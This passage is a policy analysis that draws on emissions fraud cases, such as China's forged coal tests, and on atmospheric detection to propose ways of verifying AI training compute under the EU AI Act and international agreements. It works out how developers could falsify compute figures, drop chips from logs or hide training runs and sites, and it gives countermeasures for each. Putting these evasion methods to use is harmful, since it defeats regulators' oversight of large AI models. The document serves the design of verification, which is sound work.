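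Dünnenberger and colleagues report that Quebec fines companies between CAD 40,000 and CAD 3 million for false information or failure to register. They put the fine for emissions that a company doesn't cover with allowances at CAD 3,000 to CAD 600,000 per tonne. The minister can also suspend the company's allocation of allowances. A fixed maximum fine for false information can be too low for a large emitter, which is an argument for basing the fine on a multiple of the illegal gain, as China does.

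Alberta generally reserves its harshest measures for companies that intended to give false information. If an error exceeds a materiality threshold, which is stricter for large sites, the province usually makes the company resubmit the affected figures. If a company files or pays late, the province can issue a compliance order and eventually pass the case to the government's debt collectors.

### The AI Office's powers and fines

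Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to use its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act it can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also order a developer to correct a breach, and can restrict a model or take it off the market.

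The documents should contain most of what the office needs to estimate compute itself. Erben and colleagues point out that developers must record the model's design, its training time, the computation used and the known or estimated energy consumption. A model evaluation would add little beyond the number of parameters.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include refusing a request for information, answering one with false or misleading information, and failing to notify the Commission of a model on time. The same maximum applies to all three, but the Commission must take the gravity and duration of the breach into account. It should treat late notification more leniently than a false figure, because a developer that notifies late has still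 told the Commission that the model exists.

The maximum fine is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. For one with a turnover of €100 million it is €15 million, which may not be enough to deter cheating. If that developer could save €5 million by avoiding safety duties and had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €1.5 million. Smaller developers are probably also more likely to train models close to the threshold, where understating the compute slightly is enough to avoid the duties. The Commission can make up for the low maximum only by checking such models more often.

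### Comparing two compute estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator check a declared figure by comparing the developer's estimate based on hardware with the one based on the model's architecture. They would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of a breach. They set the limit this high because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. The regulator could also ask for the inputs to both estimates and make a third from energy use.

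A tenfold gap between estimates may be a sensible basis for an accusation, but a regulator should ask questions at much smaller gaps. If the hardware estimate is 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture estimate is 9 × 10^24, they differ by a factor of only 6.7, yet the first is six times the EU threshold and the second is below it. The EPA queries a company whenever a figure looks odd, without implying that the company has broken the law. The AI Office could likewise query any gap above a factor of two and any pair of estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

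Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not detect fraud, because the developer supplies all the inputs. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, which a developer trained on 25 trillion tokens using 20,000 chips for 90 days. The true total is about 6 × 10^25. To get below the threshold, the developer could claim 4 trillion tokens and 14 days:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

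20,000 × 1,209,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two false totals agree to within 1%, which is closer than many pairs of honestly reported totals. The developer could produce them without lying about the number of parameters, the one input that the office could check in the finished model. An energy estimate would not help if the developer had adjusted it too. According to Erben and colleagues, direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

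The records that cloud companies already keep for billing and performance monitoring are one source of evidence that the developer doesn't control. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks would suggest a large training run. The regulator could apply the hardware formula to the rental records or use more detailed data on traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues caution that both methods give only an upper limit on the size of a run. Because the EU may lack the legal power to demand records from abroad, they suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for data as proof of compliance.

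Employees are another source of information. In the example, the engineers who ran the cluster would know that training took 90 days, not 14. EU whistleblower law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest considering whether compute reporting needs extra protection. A secure channel for anonymous reports would cost little and could expose a forgery that was consistent on paper, but it would work only if somebody was willing to come forward.

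### Thousands of boilers, a few dozen training runs

The AI Office could adapt the EPA's electronic checks to training runs:

| Check | Version for a training run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Utilisation between 20% and 60% | A false figure can also be within the range |
| Statistical | Comparison with similar models | There are few runs, and they differ widely |
| Algorithm | Training stages add up to the total, and both estimates agree | A developer can adjust all the figures together |
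| Outside data | Cloud invoices and electricity meters | They show total use, not what each job did |
| Year-to-year | Comparison with the developer's previous model | New chips and methods can explain large changes |

Statistical checks work well for boilers because burning a given fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, about 56 tonnes per terajoule for natural gas. Suppose the operators of 2,000 gas boilers report ratios with a standard deviation of 2%. If one operator left out 10% of a boiler's emissions, that boiler's ratio would be five standard deviations below the average, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The operator could escape this check by underreporting fuel use too, but its figures might then conflict with those it gave another agency.

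Training runs vary much more. Published hardware and architecture estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4. If that factor is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, a developer that understated its hardware figure by a third would be only 1.2 standard deviations below the average. About 12% of honest developers, or three to four in 30, would look at least as suspicious.

More runs alone wouldn't solve this. With 3,000 equally varied runs, about 350 honest ones would look that suspicious. A larger sample would let the regulator measure the normal spread more accurately, but a 30% understatement wouldn't stand out unless the spread shrank. Standard rules for measuring utilisation and counting recomputation would probably help more than extra reports. Even then, past runs could soon become a poor guide because developers keep changing their methods.

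A single run produces many more records to compare. Over 90 days, a cluster generates 2,160 hourly readings of tokens processed and power used, and a record of chip failures. Erben and colleagues' estimate of one failure every 30 minutes on 100,000 chips implies about one every two and a half hours on 20,000. The run in the example would have had roughly 860 failures in 90 days, but only about 130 in the 14 days the developer claimed. To support its claim, the developer would have to delete the records from the remaining days or invent other jobs to explain them, and the false records would have to match its orders for replacement chips. This is possible, but it would take far more work than changing two numbers in a report.

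Because there are few training runs, the AI Office could also recheck every one, as Quebec does with its emitters. If it had to check 40 models a year and each took two specialists two weeks, it would need 160 person-weeks, or between three and four full-time staff. That is a substantial share of its 36-person evaluation unit, which also has to assess the models' risks. The office could start with reports close to the threshold and those with unexplained gaps between estimates, but it should add a few at random, because carefully forged figures would give it no reason for suspicion.

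## Falsified coal data in China's carbon market

Companies in China's national carbon market were forging emissions data before trading began on 16 July 2021. The market at first covered only power plants, but these produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide, which made the market the world's largest emissions trading system. Much of the fraud concerned the carbon content of coal.

### What a laboratory report was worth

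China's carbon market limits emissions per unit of output. According to China Daily, a plant has to buy allowances if it emits more per unit of electricity than its benchmark permits. A plant that reports lower emissions therefore saves money or has allowances left to sell. The first compliance deadline, at the end of 2021, covered emissions from 2019 and 2020.

The environment ministry's 2021 guideline for power plants, *企业温室气体排放核算方法与报告指南 发电设施*, gives this formula:

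Emissions = coal burned × heating value × carbon per unit of heat × 0.99 × 44/12

The 0.99 is the share of the carbon assumed to burn, and 44/12 converts carbon into carbon dioxide. To find the carbon content, a plant that can't test its coal daily takes a sample every day, mixes the samples at the end of the month and has the mixture tested within 30 days. A plant with no valid test had to assume 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule (GJ) of heat, whatever type of coal it burned.

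Most coal contains less carbon than that. 司, 宋 and 司 (2026), in *不同煤种单位热值碳含量差异及其在煤电企业掺配降碳中的应用研究*, tested the types of coal delivered to the power plant in Henan province where they work. The averages ranged from 0.02646 for a high-quality coal to 0.03018 for a cheap, high-ash coal, so the default was 11% to 27% too high. These results give an idea of the gap, but one plant's deliveries don't represent the whole country.

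The coal plant in the earlier sections burns 100,000 tonnes of coal a year, which contain 2.5 million GJ of heat. Using the default, it would report 304,557 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table shows how much it could save by using a laboratory result instead, at the market's opening price of 48 yuan a tonne (Carbon Brief, *In-depth Q&A*). The last column uses the lower default that the ministry introduced in 2022.

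| Laboratory result (tonnes of carbon per GJ) | Reported emissions (tonnes) | Saving against the old default | Saving against the 2022 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03018 | 273,883 | 30,674 tonnes (1.5 million yuan) | 6,080 tonnes (0.3 million yuan) |
| 0.02646 | 240,124 | 64,433 tonnes (3.1 million yuan) | 39,839 tonnes (1.9 million yuan) |

A plant that honestly tested its coal was entitled to this saving. Plants that had thrown away their coal samples were the most tempted to falsify results, because they could no longer get real ones.

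许昌市生态环境局's *禹州市6月份 某电厂涉温室气体排放案* describes a power plant in the city of Xuchang that had to cover 524,958 tonnes of emissions for 2019 and 2020 but had free allowances for only 417,659, which left it 20% short. The city's environment bureau penalised the plant for not handing in the missing allowances and did not accuse it of falsification. If a plant in that position had used the default, replacing it with a laboratory result of 0.02646 would have cut its reported emissions by 21% and turned the shortage into a small surplus.

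### The Inner Mongolia case and the inspections

The first case became public on 2 July 2021, two weeks before trading opened. The city government of Wuhai, in Inner Mongolia, released documents showing that the provincial authorities had punished a company for falsifying data that affected its allowances, according to Carbon Pulse's *Municipal govt confirms company caught falsifying China ETS data* (2021). Reports that month also accused a Beijing consultancy, Zhongtan Nengtou, of helping power companies manipulate their figures. The ministry later named Inner Mongolia Erdos High-tech Materials as a client whose test reports the consultancy had altered, so the two stories probably concern the same fraud. How the provincial authorities first caught the company is less clear.

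On 14 July, the vice environment minister, Zhao Yingmin, told journalists that new regulations would fill a gap in the penalties for falsifying data (S&P Global, 2021). Trading began two days later, before those regulations were in place.

Carbon Pulse's *China orders new check of all ETS emissions* reports that the ministry then ordered regional authorities to re-examine all the market's emissions data for 2019 and 2020, weeks before the first deadline. It also sent out 31 inspection teams from October to December. They took and tested coal samples, checked production data and compared company records with the reporting forms, according to Dialogue Earth. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* adds that the teams concentrated on the firms that prepared and checked the reports, and on the power companies that had hired them.

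### Four firms and the traces they left

On 14 March 2022 the ministry published its findings on four firms, which S&P Global (2022) describes in detail.

Zhongtan Nengtou advised power companies on their reports. The ministry found that the firm had forged coal test reports and told clients to send in false samples. It knew that some clients had not kept their monthly coal samples from 2019 and 2020, and advised them to prepare substitutes. In its contracts, it promised to turn a plant's allowances from a loss into a profit. It also misreported the amount of coal burned and heat supplied. Inspectors found several versions of the same project's production and coal reports, with different values.

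Some power companies sent many months' samples at once to Liaoning Dongmei, a testing laboratory, although the rules required monthly tests. The ministry found that the laboratory had altered the sampling and testing dates so that the reports appeared to come from different months. An inspector could detect this by comparing the reports with the laboratory's records of when samples arrived. The laboratory's quality controls were so poor that the ministry found it hard to tell whether the test results themselves were real.

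The other two firms were verifiers. Qingdao Xinuo's staff "mainly walked around and took pictures" on site visits, and the firm reported that they had checked original coal records that did not exist. At SinoCarbon, a large Beijing firm, the people who signed the reports had not carried out the verifications. The ministry said both firms overlooked obvious problems such as falsified tests. SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that clients had deceived it with false documents.

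S&P Global's account cites contradictions between documents, missing originals and dates that didn't fit, and mentions no tip-offs. Retesting old coal would have been of little use. The 2021 guideline requires plants to keep coal samples for at least a year and records for five years, so by October 2021 even a plant that followed it could have discarded all its samples from 2019 and most of those from 2020.

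The first penalties were small. The maximum fine for false reporting was 30,000 yuan, according to Sustainable Investor's *China Identifies Data Fraud in Carbon Market*, and Anhui province fined one company 20,000 yuan. In the example above, the maximum fine would have been between 1% and 2% of the money saved, so forgery could be profitable even if the authorities were certain to discover it. Carbon Pulse's *China uncovers another case of ETS data fraud* also calls the available sanctions weak.

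### How China changed the rules

The quickest fix was to lower the default, which reduced the reward for falsifying test results. On 8 June 2022 the ministry cut it by 8.1%, to 0.03085, according to S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022). The article, which relies largely on SinoCarbon, attributes the falsification to the high default. SinoCarbon had an obvious interest in blaming the default, but the arithmetic supports that explanation. The cut removed 80% of the saving from a false result for the cheap coal in the table and 38% for the better coal. Plants still had some incentive to test honestly, though they could also still save money by falsifying results.

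The ministry also made it harder to invent data afterwards. Plants must now upload each month's fuel use, carbon content and supporting documents within 40 days of the end of the month, so they can no longer wait until the year is over, see how many allowances they lack and then fabricate twelve monthly samples to reduce the shortfall. Plants can also connect their monitoring equipment directly to the national platform, which removes some of the steps at which an employee could change a figure.

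Each plant also needs a data quality control plan, which resembles an EU monitoring plan and requires the province's approval. The 2021 guideline already required such plans and monthly reports, but it came too late for the 2019 and 2020 data. In its explanation of a later notice, *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022), the ministry (生态环境部) told plants to update their plans from April 2022. Xue reported in the South China Morning Post that detailed instructions for verifiers followed in 2023, including how to check coal quantities and carbon content.

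City, provincial and national officials now review the reports in turn, using software that flags unusual values. Provinces choose and pay the verifiers, so a plant cannot reward a lenient one. But public selection was not a sufficient safeguard in the first round, when Henan's provincial environment department arranged for SinoCarbon to verify the Xuchang plant's reports for 2019 and 2020. Nothing suggests that SinoCarbon did that job badly, but the ministry later accused it of perfunctory work elsewhere. Dünnenberger and colleagues also note that no accreditation body yet licenses China's verifiers.

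Serious penalties came last. In August 2023 China's highest court and prosecution service made consultants, laboratories and verifiers criminally liable for falsifying carbon data, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)*. Regulations in force since 1 May 2024 set fines at five to ten times the illegal gain. If offenders must also give up the gain, a fivefold fine deters cheating when the chance of being caught is above about 17%, and a tenfold fine when it is above about 9%.

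The fine depends on how much each offender gained. A laboratory that received 10,000 yuan for forged reports would be fined only 50,000 to 100,000 yuan on that basis, even if its client saved millions. The regulations therefore set minimum fines for cases where the illegal income is small or impossible to determine. A verifier can also lose the right to work in the market.

The basic arrangement continued in 2026. A notice issued in early February requires verifiers appointed by the provinces to check the 2025 data and submit their reports to the ministry by 31 December. The market now includes cement, steel and aluminium producers as well as power plants.

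### Did the data improve?

The best evidence of better reporting is that most companies in the market now measure the carbon content of their coal, according to the ministry's 2024 report. This doesn't prove that the measurements are honest, since the forged reports of 2019 and 2020 would also have counted as measurements. In November 2022 the ministry proposed stricter benchmarks for coal plants, which S&P Global's *China tightens emissions benchmarks for coal plants in national carbon market* (2022) links to better carbon accounting. The proposal was sensible because plants that replaced a high default value with a measurement would report lower emissions without burning less coal.

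Other figures are less informative. The ministry reports compliance rates above 99.6% for both 2021 and 2022, but a company complies by covering the emissions it reports, even if the report is false. Provinces rated the timeliness and quality of verifiers' work as acceptable in 99.7% of 16,611 evaluations, so the ratings do little to distinguish careful verifiers from careless ones. In March 2026, Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* reported a penalty of 424 million yuan for a company in Ningxia, which shows that the authorities will now impose large fines. But that company had failed to hand over allowances, which is much easier to detect than a false coal sample.

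A representative of a development organisation told Dünnenberger and colleagues that fraud had become much harder and that most remaining errors were not deliberate. The representative said that operators often don't know how to calculate or report a figure, and that unusual values become rarer as they gain experience. This is plausible, especially in newly added industries and poorer provinces, but it is one person's view and is based on errors that somebody noticed. Good forgeries are harder to notice than clumsy mistakes because their values look normal. The ministry could test the claim by retesting a random selection of stored coal samples and publishing how far the results differed from what the plants had reported.

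### The same forgery in a training run

Most of the forgery took place before a verifier saw the data. If a plant sent a laboratory coal it had not burned, the laboratory could test the sample correctly and issue a genuine report. A verifier could then check every calculation, find no mistake and approve a false emissions total. Careful verifiers would have caught the cruder forgeries, but they could hardly have caught this one without evidence from outside the plant's files.

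In a training run, the data are most exposed between the chips and the summary that the developer gives its auditor. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 16 days at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. If the developer removes 3,000 chips from the logs before the auditor arrives, the remaining 17,000 give

17,000 × 1,382,400 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

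The utilisation is still a normal 40%, and every remaining log entry is genuine. The model formula would reveal the gap unless the developer also lowered the reported number of training tokens, just as Zhongtan Nengtou changed the coal and heat figures as well as the carbon content.

Most of the methods in the coal case have a close equivalent:

| Coal data | Training data | Record that could expose it |
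|---|---|---|
| Test of coal the plant never burned | Genuine logs from a smaller job, presented as the main run | The cloud company's usage records |
| Understated coal use | Chips left out of the count | Delivery records with serial numbers, electricity meters |
| Altered test dates | Logs written or edited after the run | Copies or fingerprints deposited each day |
| Several versions of one report | Different chip-hour totals for engineers, accountants and the regulator | Invoices and internal accounts |

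Daily deposits would serve the same purpose for compute as monthly uploads do for coal. The developer could send the authority the kind of cryptographic fingerprint described in the previous section for each day's logs, without revealing anything about the model. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to start keeping false logs on the first day, often before it knew whether the run would end near the threshold. If it sent only a single fingerprint at the end of the run, it could wait until it knew the total before deciding whether to falsify the logs.

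A false log can still have a valid fingerprint, just as a plant can send in a false coal sample on time every month. The auditor needs to collect some readings itself, as the Chinese inspectors took their own coal. It could copy the raw readings without warning during ten randomly chosen hours of the run and later compare them with the developer's logs. If the developer had falsified the logs for a fifth of the hours, the auditor would have about an 89% chance of having copied readings from at least one of those hours. If the developer had left 3,000 chips out of the logs for the whole run, the omission would show up in any of the ten.

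A third party's records are useful to an auditor only if the third party doesn't profit from the same lie. Liaoning Dongmei was an outside laboratory, but it had a reason to falsify dates because its customers wanted it to. A cloud company has less reason to understate compute because it charges by chip-hour, so recording too few hours would reduce its revenue or contradict its invoices. If it also owns shares in the developer, the auditor should look for a second source, such as the electricity supplier. Advisers who help prepare a compute report should not be paid according to the result, an arrangement that Zhongtan Nengtou's promises to its clients seem to invite.

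The developer should also keep saved copies of the model until the audit and any recheck are over, since they are the closest equivalent to stored coal. The daily fingerprints should cover every job on the cluster. If they covered only the main run, a developer that had left out 3,000 chips could wait until the auditor asked about them, then fabricate logs of another job to account for their use.

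## Detecting underreporting from the atmosphere and from space

Chinese inspectors needed company files and laboratory records to expose the forged coal tests. For some gases, scientists can check reported emissions without entering a factory, because the escaped gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. They have twice found emissions far above what countries reported under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer and now also limits some greenhouse gases.

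### From a concentration to an emission

The amount of a long-lived gas in the atmosphere grows by what people emit and shrinks by what sunlight and chemical reactions destroy. Global emissions are therefore

Emissions = yearly increase + yearly loss

For example, emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, can be estimated from its concentration in the atmosphere. The average concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion in 2023, to 36.8, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was about 12,000 tonnes. The gas lasts 228 years on average, so the atmosphere also lost 36.8 ÷ 228, or 0.16 parts per trillion, which is about 2,000 tonnes. Emissions equal the increase plus the loss, or about 14,000 tonnes, close to the published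 estimate of 14,200 ± 700.

The published figure comes from a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and moves air between them. It uses measurements from five remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. Most factories are in the northern hemisphere and air crosses the equator slowly, so a widening difference in concentration between the hemispheres is a second sign that emissions are rising.

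To find out where a gas comes from, scientists need a station downwind of the source, such as Gosan in South Korea. A weather model traces each air sample back along its path and calculates how much a tonne emitted in each area would have raised the reading:

Rise above background = (sensitivity to area 1 × emissions of area 1) + (sensitivity to area 2 × emissions of area 2) + … + error

A computer can use many samples taken under different winds to find the emissions that best fit the readings. This calculation is called an inversion because it works backwards from the readings to their causes.

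Many combinations of emissions fit the measurements almost equally well, so researchers usually combine the measurements with a starting estimate, weighting each by one divided by the square of its uncertainty. Suppose the starting estimate for a region is 2,000 ± 2,000 tonnes and the measurements alone imply 8,000 ± 1,000. The combined result is 6,800 ± 900. If the nearest station is so far away that the measurements imply 8,000 ± 20,000, the result is about 2,060 ± 1,990. This looks like confirmation of the starting estimate, although the measurements contributed almost nothing. Anyone who uses an inversion to check a government's figure should therefore ask whether the starting estimate came from that government and how much the measurements reduced its uncertainty.

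### CFC-11: a banned gas returns

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make insulating foam until the Montreal Protocol phased out its production. Countries reported close to zero production from 2006 onward. Old foam still leaks the gas, but less each year, so the atmospheric concentration should have fallen faster each year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that it instead fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, and then by only about 1.0. The paper used a simple model to estimate that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%.

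The slowdown had other possible explanations. Leaks from old foam could explain it only if the leak rate had doubled in 15 years, which the researchers thought improbable. A change in air circulation that slowed the destruction of CFC-11 was harder to rule out. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years, so at a concentration of 230 parts per trillion, the atmosphere destroys about 4 parts per trillion a year. A 10% drop in that rate would explain more than a third of the slowdown. Detailed simulations suggested that circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but simulations with constant emissions could not reproduce the growing difference between the hemispheres. In Hawaii, autumn samples high in CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, a pattern absent before 2013.

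Rigby, Park and colleagues then used stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the source, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher between 2014 and 2017 than before the rise, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and made up at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

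Investigators on the ground had already identified the industry, which the inversion could not do. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes how the campaign group found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers in 2018. Chinese authorities closed some illegal production sites, and by 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, compared with about 7,200 before 2013, as *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports.

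Atmospheric evidence was powerful here because no new production was permitted, so scientists could show that somebody was breaking the rules without accurately measuring any factory's output. But five years passed between the start of the rise and the first publication.

### HFC-23: reported cuts that the air does not confirm

HFC-23 forms in legal factories, which are supposed to destroy it. Offset credits once paid some factories to do this. From 2015 China and India relied on their own programmes, and China reported that it had cut these emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that, if the reports were right, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes a year. Measurements at the five stations implied emissions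 of 15,900 ± 900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record at the time.

Stanley and colleagues checked whether another country could be responsible. If China had made the cuts it reported, emissions from developed countries would have had to rise by 780% between 2015 and 2017, or India's by 690%, unless someone was secretly making HCFC-22 on a very large scale. They concluded that the reported cuts had probably not fully happened, that there was substantial secret production, or both. The method's record supports this conclusion, since the atmospheric estimates and the figures expected from reports differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014.

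The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) found that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts them at about 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024. For 2024, countries reported 1,003 tonnes of by-product emissions, and other known sources bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes.

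Countries also reported that their factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 that year, which would mean the factories kept about 96% of it out of the air. If the atmospheric estimate is right and the other sources emitted as much as 2,500 tonnes, the factories kept only about half of it out of the air.

Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. That difference explains about 40% of the global gap, but nobody can locate most of the rest because regional estimates cover only 43% of global emissions. Adam and colleagues note that the network cannot check Russia or India, which reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 plants in 2021 and 2022. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* adds that the network also misses factories elsewhere in China.

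The CFC-11 problem largely ended within about a year of publication, whereas the HFC-23 gap has lasted for a decade. One likely reason is that any new CFC-11 production an inspector finds is a violation. At an HCFC-22 plant, the inspector has to establish how much HFC-23 the plant destroyed, which requires meters and records inside the plant.

### Methane: finding the leak and getting an answer

Methane surveys can often trace emissions to a single site. Instruments on aircraft and satellites measure how much sunlight the gas absorbs, which gives the mass of methane in a plume. The leak rate is the mass per metre of plume times the wind speed. If a plume holds 0.5 kilograms per metre and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the site is losing 1.5 kilograms a second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. A 30% error in the wind speed causes a 30% error in the leak rate.

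*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined aircraft surveys of six American regions and estimated that producers lost about 3% of the gas they extracted, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. In 11 of 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of well-site emissions. An inventory that multiplies the number of wells by a typical leak rate can easily miss these rare, very large leaks.

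Finding a leak doesn't ensure that anyone repairs it. The United Nations Environment Programme alerts governments and companies when satellites detect large methane plumes. Its *An Eye on Methane* (2025) reports that the share of alerts that received a response rose from 1% to 12% in a year. In Algeria, the operator responded by stopping a leak that had lasted since 1999.

### Why carbon dioxide is harder

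CFC-11 has no significant natural source, but plants, soils and oceans exchange roughly 20 times as much carbon dioxide with the air each year as fossil fuels emit. A large power station typically raises the carbon dioxide in the column of air above it by less than 1%, and natural variation over a day or a season is larger. Satellites that rely on reflected sunlight can't measure through cloud or at night, so they may catch a plant's plume only a few times a year, but an emissions trading system needs an annual total accurate to within a few per cent.

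Even for industrial gases, attribution can be too coarse for enforcement. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* gives a global increase of 3,000 ± 1,200 tonnes a year in emissions of HCFC-141b, a chemical used to make foam. The best estimate for eastern China's share was 1,000 tonnes, but the range ran from a fall of 2,900 to a rise of 3,800, so the region could explain all of the increase or none of it.

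The instruments may also fail or lose support. MethaneSAT, a satellite built for the Environmental Defense Fund, lost contact with the ground in June 2025, after 15 months in orbit. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Nations Still Emit Banned Climate Pollutant HFC-23* (2025) warned that American support for the ground network that detects HFC-23 was at risk.

### What a training run reveals outside the fence

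A training run releases no distinctive gas, but it needs chips, a building, electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph the building and detect its heat, and a utility can meter its power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but cautions that such an estimate may reveal only large violations.

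Suppose a developer's sites draw 100 megawatts all year. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, that is enough for 100,000 chips. If each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves at most 60% of it, the developer could have performed no more than

100,000 × 31,536,000 × 10^15 × 0.60 ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP

The calculation gives a ceiling on the developer's total compute, not the compute used to train any one model. An error of just 10% in the ceiling is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 19 times the EU threshold. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.5 × 10^25, both figures would be far below the ceiling. The ceiling can expose a developer that claims more compute than its chips could deliver, but a developer that wants to avoid safety duties will underreport.

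An upper bound based on chip count is more useful for small developers. A company with 1,000 such chips could perform at most about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in six months, so an authority could rule out that it had trained a model above the EU threshold in that time without seeing any logs. This works only if the company has rented no other chips and reused no other model's weights.

A power meter, like a counter on the chip, doesn't show what the operations were for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even tamper-resistant meters of chip power and network traffic cannot confirm what computation the chips performed. The CFC-11 researchers had a simpler task because any new production was illegal. Running a data centre is legal, so an authority learns little from knowing that one is busy.

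### Compute accounting

A verifier needs access inside the data centre to check declared training rather than only estimate a ceiling. Compute accounting compares the total capacity of a developer's known chips with the work the developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities. The verifier confirms the entries, for instance by repeating parts of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The developer then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

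This extends the accounting for a single cluster described earlier to everything the developer owns. At 60% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4.6 million chip-hours, so the permitted remainder shrinks as the developer grows:

| Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days | Unexplained share that could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 43 million | 10.7% |
| 100,000 | 216 million | 2.1% |
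| 500,000 | 1,080 million | 0.4% |

A developer with 500,000 chips would have to account for more than 99.5% of its chip time. Even that wouldn't be enough if the developer could spread a hidden run over several quarters, so the verifier should carry unexplained hours forward.

A dishonest developer could also overstate the chip-hours a declared job used. Suppose it declares that a run on 20,000 chips took all 43.2 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation. If the chips actually achieved 40%, the run needed only 32.4 million. The other 10.8 million could supply a secret run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the register would show no gap.

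*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes detecting this by attaching power and other sensors to the chips. A verifier would look for declared jobs that ran unnecessarily slowly, used more power than needed or produced an unexpected pattern of readings. The verifier would also have to know how efficiently each job should have run, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem. A developer might also prepare false records that pass a test based on repeating random pieces of a job.

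Network limits could reduce the number of chip-hours that need checking. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones outside it. The sets could still answer customers' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables instead of the code. This would suit chips that a developer uses only to run finished models, but it would stop the developer from switching those chips to training when demand was low.

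Neither study describes a system that is ready to use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware-based methods, including those built into the chip, until researchers have built working versions and tried to defeat them. The studies also assume that a government may be trying to deceive the verifier. An authority that can enter a company's premises and fine it for lying has an easier task, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

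### Chips that nobody declared

Compute accounting misses chips that the verifier doesn't know about, so Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres separately from undeclared work in known ones. They also warn that a developer could combine a little of each, and suggest stricter limits for both to allow for this.

Satellites are best at finding the largest sites. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, using about 3 megawatts. Many ordinary factories and data centres draw as much, so such a cluster would not stand out by its heat or power use. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need about 29 megawatts, which is easier to notice. Wasil and colleagues describe how a determined developer might still hide a site by building it underground, releasing its heat into a lake or placing it inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues therefore regard satellite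 images as a supplement to other methods.

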